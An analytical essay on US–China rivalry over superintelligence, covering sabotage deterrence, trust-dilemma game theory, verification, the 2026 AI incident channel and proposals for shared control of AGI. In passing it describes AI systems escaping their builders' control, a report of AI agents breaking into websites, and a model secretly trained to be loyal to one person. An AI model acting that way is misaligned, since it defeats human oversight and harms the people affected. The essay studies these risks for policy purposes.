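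In the Harrises' executive summary, the United States would stabilize relations with its rivals through AI-powered "denial capabilities", whose description is partly redacted. Stability would come from American superiority, without an agreement with China. The brothers discussed the prerequisites for cooperation in *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. They also concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and say that national strategy should depend heavily on whether it is. If it can't be controlled, sabotaging China's efforts to build it would protect the United States only until an American lab built it.

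### A reason to negotiate, or a substitute for it?

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They don't expect governments to rush into inspections without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage would supply one. They also think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. The ability to sabotage a cheater's data centers would let them stop it.

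Delaney also argues that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American data centers, it would probably accept limits on its own program in return for an American slowdown. That would make a deal easier for Washington to accept, since both sides would be giving something up.

Abecassis, however, finds the argument circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to respond if its rival crosses the red line, but the threat means little unless the state already has inspections to tell it when the line has been crossed. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis points out that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that access won by force would need very careful checking.

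Espionage could break the circle if spies learned enough to make the first threats credible. Chinese spies might learn that much about US labs, but the United States can see less of what happens in Chinese ones. Washington could therefore face credible demands for inspection without being able to make equally credible demands itself, which is not the balance Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

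Domestic politics could also prevent a deal that both countries needed. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents might portray any negotiation under threat as weakness or surrender to blackmail. They describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centers and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage regime without clear red lines.

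Even a stable standoff might not lead to talks. Mutual vulnerability gives states a reason to negotiate, but as long as each government believed it could stop the other, neither would urgently need a treaty. Each could delay talks while it looked for a way out of its own vulnerability. A more efficient training method or a better-protected site might provide one, and the government that had it would no longer need to negotiate.

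Mazarr would drop the threat. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and make its society and data centers much harder to cripple. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so neither country could become dominant at a single moment. Neither government seemed to him to be considering preventive sabotage. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

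The threat of sabotage is dangerous and unnecessary if Mazarr is right about the pace of AI progress, but if he is wrong, his plan has no obvious way to stop recursive AI self-improvement. A country with well-protected data centers and a promise that nobody would attack them would also have less reason to let inspectors in.

### What the Cold War precedent supports

During the Cold War, deterrence did come before arms control. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949. After nearly going to war over Cuba in 1962, the two countries set up a hotline and agreed to stop most nuclear tests in 1963. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987, 38 years after the first Soviet test. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September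 2026 puts them at roughly the stage the United States and the Soviet Union reached with the 1963 hotline.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off superintelligence for "some years", so their plan would need to go through the remaining stages far faster than the superpowers did. It would also need a stricter agreement. The superpowers negotiated about weapons they already had, and both kept adding warheads after the 1972 agreements. As Aschenbrenner argued, an agreement on superintelligence couldn't leave that much room for further buildup.

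A closer parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had the bomb and didn't use force to keep its monopoly. According to Mazarr, nuclear peace in the decades that followed depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while the proposed AI regime depends on both sides being able to strike first.

Arms control also benefited from conditions that AI lacks so far. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites to count missile silos. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so the United States didn't have to give up a large lead to get a deal.

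AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that favours an early agreement. A nuclear missile doesn't launch itself, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, but an AI system might escape the control of the country that built it. That gives each government its own reason for restraint, as Tegmark argued.

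## Could the United States and China agree before either wins?

If both governments feared losing control of AI, they could in principle agree on limits without first threatening each other's data centers. Katzke and Futerman made an early case for this in *The Manhattan Trap*, a month after the Commission called for a crash program.

"The Manhattan Trap" works out what follows from the two assumptions behind the call to race: that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive. Someone who rejects either assumption can ignore the rest of the argument, but also has much less reason to want a race.

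### Three ways a race could defeat its purpose

Advocates of a US race to superintelligence want to keep the country safe and democratic. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would have to survive three dangers in turn: a war while it was building superintelligence, the loss of control over the superintelligence once it was built, and the end of US democracy if the country kept control.

They expect a war because China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, much as Hendrycks and colleagues later argued. They see only three situations in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to beat. The United States might hide its project, but China would probably notice something so large. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would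 be very close and leave no spare time for safety. Better security wouldn't help much either. If Chinese spies could steal the model weights, China would keep up, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Policymakers' skepticism also makes an early agreement less likely, since a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't sign a treaty to prevent it.

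Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they point out that an AI able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it stopped obeying. A decisive lead would also require extremely rapid progress, which is when control is hardest, since methods that worked on one system might fail on a much stronger one a few weeks later. People who believe more strongly in a decisive advantage should therefore worry more about losing control.

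The third danger is that success would make a coup much easier. The company, project leader or officials who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China. Katzke and Futerman think the AI would have to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Which orders are unconstitutional is a political question, and a secret project in a hurry would leave the public out of the decision. Aschenbrenner's proposal for the Senate to confirm the project's leaders would help at the start, but senators would have little power over those leaders later.

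Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add two slower dangers. Repeated disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse, or people could hand more and more decisions to AI systems that each do as they are told, until nobody is really in charge. With war, misuse and AI takeover, these make five possible catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Getting AI systems to do what their designers intend would directly remove only one of the five. The others could also arise years after the first AGI, so a country that won the race wouldn't necessarily be safe.

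Supporters of racing have a good reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out themselves. Slowing AI down could also slow safety research, because researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, and those systems may soon do safety research too. The two philosophers answer that if racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. AI systems that speed up safety research could make up some of that time, but a race would also push companies to use them to build the next model. Many safety tests also matter only if somebody is willing to stop when a system fails one, and legislatures and negotiators with China can't easily work twice as fast to keep up.

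### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Even if all of this is true, the two countries might still race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game to describe how supporters of a race see the situation. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

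Katzke and Futerman instead see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They argue that a country that raced alone might still start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy, so it should prefer joint restraint even to winning. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference between the two games.

| | China restrains | China races |
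|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| **United States races** | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by also holding back and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Joint restraint and a race are therefore both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

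Let p be the chance, in Washington's view, that China will restrain itself. The United States can expect 4p from restraint, and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Restraint is at least as good if

**4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3**

If each government is 60% sure that the other will hold back, restraint has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing has one of 2.6. That doubt alone would lead both to race, even though each would prefer that neither did.

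The two-thirds threshold depends on the invented numbers. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. This reading assumes that each pair in their table lists the second player's payoff first, as their argument requires. With these payoffs, Washington would need only a one in nine chance that China was restraining itself to justify doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries could cooperate without being very sure of each other, because a race is so much worse than joint restraint.

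Another of their examples shows why a government might knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision, even if superintelligence were no safer.

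### How good would verification have to be?

Suppose Washington initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China is restraining itself. With the payoffs in the table, that is too low to make restraint Washington's better choice. Now suppose that satellites, inspectors and informants would together catch a secret project 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. In 100 such situations, China would restrain itself in 50 and cheat in 50, and the verifiers would catch 40 of the cheats. They would find nothing in the other 60, and China would be restraining itself in 50 of those. So if the verifiers find nothing, the chance that China is restraining itself rises to 83%, which is high enough to make restraint Washington's better choice.

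A 50% chance of catching a secret project would be just enough here. But if Washington started with only 20% confidence in China, the verifiers would have to catch about 88% of secret projects. Lower trust would therefore require better verification, while also making both countries less willing to admit inspectors.

Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal which weapons a country has and how to attack them. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general, but they think superintelligence is different because a project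 to build it would need the very largest data centers, and nothing else in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. Governments could also keep those data centers separate from the ones that run military AI, so that inspectors would see little beyond the project.

Superintelligence projects are probably not so separate from commercial AI. The companies with the most capable AI systems sell them to businesses and governments, and use the same data centers to serve customers and train the next model. An inspector could easily see that a large training run was under way, but it would be much harder to show that it was meant to produce superintelligence rather than the next commercial product. A rule against all training above a certain size would be easier to check, but it would limit an industry that the rest of the economy already depends on.

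Katzke and Futerman also think countries would hardly need to enforce a treaty, since no rational government would want to build superintelligence once it trusted the others not to. Inspections would mainly create initial trust, and years of compliance would add to it. But it is just as rational to race against a rival who is racing. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable outcomes, and two perfectly rational governments could remain stuck in a race that neither wants.

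### What if cheating is invisible and the prize is total?

Aschenbrenner called an early treaty "fanciful" because he thought a few months of secret work could give a cheat a decisive advantage. The payoff table gives 0 to a country that restrains itself while its rival races, but that may be far too high if the country would fall permanently under its rival's power. If the payoff were −10 and the other numbers stayed the same, Washington would need to be 92% confident that China would restrain itself, up from 67%. If Washington initially thought China was equally likely to comply or cheat, verifiers would have to catch about 92% of secret projects to give it that confidence.

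Katzke and Futerman's argument has a problem because they accept that superintelligence would be decisive. That makes a race terrible, which favors restraint, but it also makes it terrible to be the only country that holds back. Their one-in-nine threshold leaves out most of the second effect, because they assume that restraining alone is only slightly worse than a joint race.

A government might also want to dominate. If it valued being the only country with superintelligence at 5 and joint restraint at 4, the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could still hold if cheating were detected early. Suppose a country that cheats gets 5 if nobody notices, but only 2 if the other side finds out and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth less than 4 on average if the chance of detection is above one in three. But the other side has to find out while it can still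 catch up, so a treaty would need much stricter limits on suspicious activity if an intelligence explosion could take weeks than if it would take years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of an AI race would gain complete dominance over its rival. They argue that advanced AI might easily defeat a rival with today's AI but not one that was only slightly behind, whereas supporters of racing tend to imagine a level of AI that defeats anything one level below it. The winner might need, for example, to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. A lead that large is hard to keep if the rival can steal the leader's models or train its own on their answers. They rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

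If they are right, both the reward for cheating and the penalty for trusting a cheat are smaller. This matters for their case because, in their own table, each country still does better by racing. After listing the dangers of a race, they lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, but racing alone is still worth 4 and joint restraint 3. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on racing alone being worth less than its supporters think, and on each country being able to influence whether the other races.

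Verification could also get harder over time. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would make a project harder to spot. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might gain time, but it couldn't last forever if it relied on counting large data centers.

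### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In a trust dilemma, each country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race, so it matters a great deal whether China is racing. Lovely found almost no evidence in the Commission's 2024 report that China was racing, and Chan testified in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view in October 2026. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if Washington fears that regulation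 would help China.

China's official plans point the same way. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI rather than for building the most powerful system. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent says this is because China wants to build up its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If China's government expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years, it would probably buy every chip it could get.

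Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek openly wants AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025. The government could also be hiding a project, but if Katzke and Futerman are right that such a project is very hard to hide, the lack of evidence counts against one. Most likely, Beijing has no crash program but has companies and data centers it could use to start one. Rendall and colleagues fear that Beijing will feel compelled to launch a crash program if it comes to believe the American claim that the two countries are in a race.

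China's leaders have more reason to think the United States is racing. A congressional commission has asked for a crash program, the White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. American policy has been less consistent than these statements, since the US government let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Still, if China's leaders applied the two-thirds rule to the statements, they could easily conclude that they should race too.

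### What China has proposed

Three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China offered to host its headquarters there. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Its 13 points cover subjects including computing infrastructure, open-source development, data, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries. Xi Jinping promoted the organization again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

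China's proposal is nearly the opposite of the allied-lead plans. China would include every country from the start and begin by sharing the technology, without waiting for one side to win. That could appeal to countries that expect to be left out of an American coalition, and it fits the *Global Times* complaint that Amodei wanted to exclude China from AI governance.

But the action plan wouldn't stop a race to superintelligence. It calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, but it sets no limit on how powerful a system a country may build and doesn't provide for foreign inspections of Chinese data centers. Its support for open-source AI could make control harder, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. On paper, China's regulators do take the risk of losing human control seriously, and they include it in the AI safety framework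 they revised in September 2025.

China was proposing a broad institution with weak rules, but the United States did not want a global institution at all. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations that same month that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Talks between just the two countries were easier to start.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

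American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first round of talks on AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new dialogue began under Trump, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges a few days before the September summit as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that the American assessment was also positive.

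The two leaders sounded less alike. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that both countries were responsible for keeping AI development under human control.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints the two governments' official texts together, and their content is almost the same. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised the "next exchange" by November and the State Council promised it in November, so both seem to have counted the September talks as the first. These passages include no limits on AI development and no inspections.

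A channel would also be harder to set up than it sounds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the channel. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Chan gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

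On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met on 19 November anyway, and each side gave its own account of what they had agreed.

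Bessent said that humans must take part in any military decision AI makes and that AI may not carry out "major military actions" by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This account is broader than Bessent's but vaguer. The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

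Trump went further the next day and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out.

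The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, so in that sense the exchange due by November took place. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue or compared the testing methods that Bessent had mentioned.

The talks could still matter for the trust dilemma. A government that learns its rival also fears losing control has some reason to think the rival is more likely to hold back. But words alone shouldn't change its view much, since a government that planned to race would say the same things. The military promise is especially hard to check because outsiders can't tell whether a person decided to launch an attack or only approved a machine's recommendation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that military AI could leave leaders too little time to use a hotline.

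Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to, according to VOA. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That leaves the United States unwilling to give up its lead and China unwilling to lock in second place. McGuire still saw the talks as useful for building confidence.

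### From national programs to common rules

Katzke and Futerman want leaders to recognize the danger first and then agree not to build superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would cover only projects that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI, and states would deal with autonomous drones, cyberweapons and AI-designed bioweapons in separate agreements. Verification would start with satellites, supported by whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips.

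The proposal is more a direction than a plan, since it doesn't specify how large a training run the treaty would allow, which body would send the inspectors, what would happen if an inspector and a government disagreed, or whether the ban would ever end. Each country would give up the chance to win, so no winner would have to hand anything over later. The United States would give up more because it is ahead.

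Rendall and colleagues propose a smaller step, cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety research. This proposal and their evidence on China are their main additions to the earlier papers. They doubt that states would accept the monitoring a treaty needs, and they expect an international agency or a joint monopoly on advanced AI to face the obstacles that stopped such plans for atomic energy. Safety research could go ahead without such monitoring or institutions. They would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

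The United States could start alone by publishing its best safety methods. It wants China's AI to stay under control too, since a runaway Chinese superintelligence would threaten everyone. During the Cold War, it similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues think sharing safety research would also signal that Washington didn't want a race.

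That could start immediately and needs no inspectors, but it leaves both national programs in place. It might even speed them up, because a government that has learned how to control a more powerful system has less reason to avoid building it. It also does nothing about the fear of domination, which Hendrycks and Khoja argue would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

Neither paper explains how a country would wind down a crash program. By then, the United States would have signed multiyear contracts and built the data centers, and China might have started its own program in response. Each country would find the other's promise to stop harder to believe than a promise never to start, because the other would still have its chips, staff and latest model weights.

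## What could bind the winner to share control?

Under the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust it to give them up afterward. A promise to share control of AGI after winning the race requires even more trust, because a decisive advantage in AI would leave every other country powerless against the winner, which the few bombs the United States had in 1946 did not.

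A president could sincerely promise to share control of AGI, then change their mind after the US wins the race, or lose an election to someone who never agreed to the deal. Other governments can foresee this, so the promise does little good when the US most needs them to believe it. Rivals keep racing or prepare to attack, and allies hesitate to send their best equipment. James Fearon used the same logic in 1995 to explain some preventive wars. A state may attack a rival that is growing stronger because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

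An honest leader therefore has its own reason to accept limits that it can't remove after it has won.

### The same promise before and after a decisive advantage

An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. Let G be what the leader would gain by taking sole control instead of sharing it, and let P be the penalty other countries could impose if it did. A self-interested leader keeps its promise if

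**P > G**

Before the leader has a decisive advantage, sole control gives it a system only somewhat better than everyone else's, so G might be 20. Other countries could stop selling it chips, close their markets or sabotage its data centers, for a penalty of 30. Because the penalty is larger than G, the leader keeps its word.

Once the leader has a decisive advantage, sole control gives it power over every other country, so G might rise to 60. It can also now protect its data centers and do without foreign suppliers, so the penalty falls to 5. Breaking its promise would then leave it 55 better off.

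The leader would still have reason to keep some promises. If it would gain only 2 by withholding a new cancer drug from other countries, a penalty of 5 is enough to deter it. This makes the allied-lead plans' offers of medicine fairly believable, but it doesn't do the same for promises about power, such as Aschenbrenner's guarantee that the United States wouldn't interfere in China's affairs.

The winner might also never gain a decisive advantage. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists competitors soon catching up as one possible outcome of building AGI. The penalty for breaking an agreement would then stay high, and an ordinary treaty might be enough. But anyone who counts on competitors catching up gives up the main argument for a crash program, which is that it could secure a decisive advantage.

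### Powers that partners could hold in advance

Partners have the most bargaining power before the leader wins, so they would need to use it then to secure lasting constraints on the leader. They could try to ensure that the leader would still face a high penalty for breaking its word, or they could reduce what it would gain by doing so.

Other countries' control of the chip supply keeps the penalty high. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold such equipment from the United States or to supply China instead, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note by a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The threat weakens as the United States stockpiles chips, and could disappear if AI helped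 it build its own machines.

Letting partners vote on training runs would give them a say before each new model exists. They could refuse a run that threatened to produce a decisive advantage, but only if they could identify that run beforehand and the leader complied with the vote.

Joint custody of the model weights would make it harder for one country to take sole control. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding member of a joint project a part, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Every founder's leadership would also have access to kill switches in the data centers, so the partners could shut the machines down if the United States seized the buildings.

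The example gives an idea of how reliable a switch would have to be. Suppose it works with probability k when the leader tries to take sole control, and that the leader pays the penalty of 5 either way. The leader keeps its promise if

**5 > 60 × (1 − k)**

The switch would therefore have to work about 92% of the time. Now suppose that a failed attempt would also cost the leader its share of the joint project, worth 20. The condition becomes

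**5 + 20k > 60 × (1 − k)**

and a switch that works 69% of the time is enough. A leader that already benefits from a joint project is easier to bind, which is a good reason to start sharing the benefits early.

Even 69% might be hard to achieve against the country that owns the data center. The data center needs a usable copy of the weights to run the model, and the host's engineers might find a way to copy it. They might also find and disconnect the switch. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", and a host that failed to unlock them would still have the researchers who knew how to train another model. Forethought would also put half of the project's computing power outside the United States, a cruder but probably more dependable safeguard.

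### Would state ownership make sharing easier?

A state-run project would have one owner, which could sign an agreement and carry it out without first binding several companies by law or contract. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit, at least if the state declared them all.

Stronger security would help too, because joint custody means little if a spy can steal the whole model. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from than several companies. But it would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought isn't sure which effect would be larger.

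A central project could also prepare for an agreement from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team to develop technology for verifying possible international limits on AI. A separate geopolitics division would track rivals and plan for emergencies such as the theft of model weights, threats of military action and power grabs inside the project. The verification team could save years of work later, although other countries would want to test its tools before trusting them.

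Secrecy makes it harder to bind the winner to share control. Foreign partners can't inspect work that is kept secret from them, and a legislature can tighten the rules after the project succeeds. In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a secrecy law that cut Britain off, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb.

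Military ownership would make sharing even harder. If the armed forces owned the most capable AI and had built their plans around it, they would see joint control as a form of disarmament. In the example, G would be larger because the owner had already found uses for sole control.

Forethought's main worry in 2024 was concentration of power. With no competing Western project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as an AI secretly trained to be loyal to one person. A project could have rules against such abuses, but Forethought asks what would stop it from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". Foreign governments would have to ask the same question about any veto the project had given them.

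Forethought thinks China might respond to a single American project by centralizing its own AI development, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would then find it difficult to slow down, let alone share control.

Forethought was very uncertain, but its best guess was that a single Western project would do more harm than good. State ownership would make it easier for the winner to share control, but also more tempting to refuse. Partners would do better to get their powers written into the law that creates the project than to accept a promise of powers later.

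*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes spreading control through private ownership, by letting investors around the world own shares in the companies that build AGI. It argues that this is more practical than a Manhattan Project or an international organisation, especially if AGI is near. Foreign shareholders would have a legal claim on the profits from the start. But the courts of the company's home country would have to enforce that claim, and a government with a decisive advantage could override the courts.

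### Four designs for shared control

Forethought's 2026 note is one of several proposals that go beyond a general promise to cooperate. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for limits that would prevent AGI altogether. Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty for a halt in November 2025.

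All four express limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer makes while training or running a model.

| | Forethought | Hausenloy and colleagues | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, then others | Open to all countries | The US and China first, then others | Open to all, led by the US and China |
| Who decides | Votes by investment, 52% American | No voting rule | Governments set fixed caps | The US and China, by consensus |
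| Training limits | Approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the laboratory | Hard caps on training (10²⁷ FLOP in one example) and on running AI | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² |
| Verification | Oversight of large training runs | Cloud companies' records and mutual checks | Reports of computing use and secure chips | Inspectors, chip tracking and intelligence |
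| Enforcement | Exclusion from AI trade | Export controls on chips | Law, liability and limits built into chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action |
| First step | Democracies form a bloc and bargain with the US | National bans on large training runs | National oversight and liability | Declarations and exchange of information |

### A joint project with an American majority

The nine founders in Forethought's plan would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

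The plan gives the United States 52% of the equity and allocates votes in proportion to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would require two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them. If they all sided with the United States, together they would have 67% of the vote, just over the two-thirds required.

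But the United States might not need other countries' votes to reach two-thirds. The remaining equity consists of 10% for countries that follow the rules and 23% for sale to new members, including companies, though companies would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and their shares were excluded from the vote total, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%. Only the rule about founders would then restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves that rule out.

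Other countries also couldn't punish the United States against its will, because enforcement counts as a major decision and they would have at most 48% of the vote. Protection against an American takeover would have to come from the kill switches, the split weights and the foreign data centers. The draft treaty includes the foreign data centers but doesn't mention the other two.

Forethought argues that Washington has reason to give up this much control, because it would share the costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its chip supply while keeping most of the control. Since it would give up so little, its partners' threats wouldn't have to be very credible to persuade it. This is a good argument that Washington might sign, but also a reason to doubt that the agreement would bind it afterwards.

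Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stay below the training limit and not attack members. Forethought hopes this would discourage theft and racing. The sovereignty promise would be the hardest part to believe, as with Aschenbrenner's similar offer.

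The whole treaty would be temporary. Members would settle permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first, so they might negotiate after the United States had a decisive advantage. Forethought took Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as its model. The United States held 61% of Intelsat under its interim terms and accepted a much smaller vote under the permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. That is encouraging, but if the United States had refused, communications satellites couldn't have protected it from the other members' reaction, as AGI might.

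Forethought calls the plan tentative and doesn't currently intend to develop it further. It also accepts that the project might speed up AI by paying for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, but considers this worthwhile because a developer that is far ahead can stop without being overtaken.

### A laboratory outside any great power

Hausenloy and colleagues instead addressed the problem of a powerful host by proposing a laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore. Training advanced AI anywhere else would be illegal. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to more capable models only after showing that the first ones were safe.

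Putting the laboratory in a neutral country would prevent a great power from seizing it simply by locking the doors. But Singapore couldn't defend the laboratory against the United States or China. The consortium would also be the winner of the race, so somebody would have to bind it, and its members would still need a way to decide what the laboratory did. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommended the consortium, said the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Hausenloy and colleagues gave no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the United States wanted to train a model and China didn't.

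Hausenloy and colleagues considered the objection that better algorithms would let people train dangerous models with less computing power, and replied that the consortium could keep lowering the limit. They set aside whether governments would agree to any of this. Miotti later helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which turned the ban on large training runs into treaty text.

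The 2023 plan quickly became outdated. Hausenloy and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP with the leading models of the time in mind, but by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with about four times as much.

### Stopping before anyone wins

Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody could control superintelligence. If he is right, the country that built it would have no control to share, and G in the example would be negative. The United States and China would each decide for their own reasons not to build it, then make an agreement with other countries.

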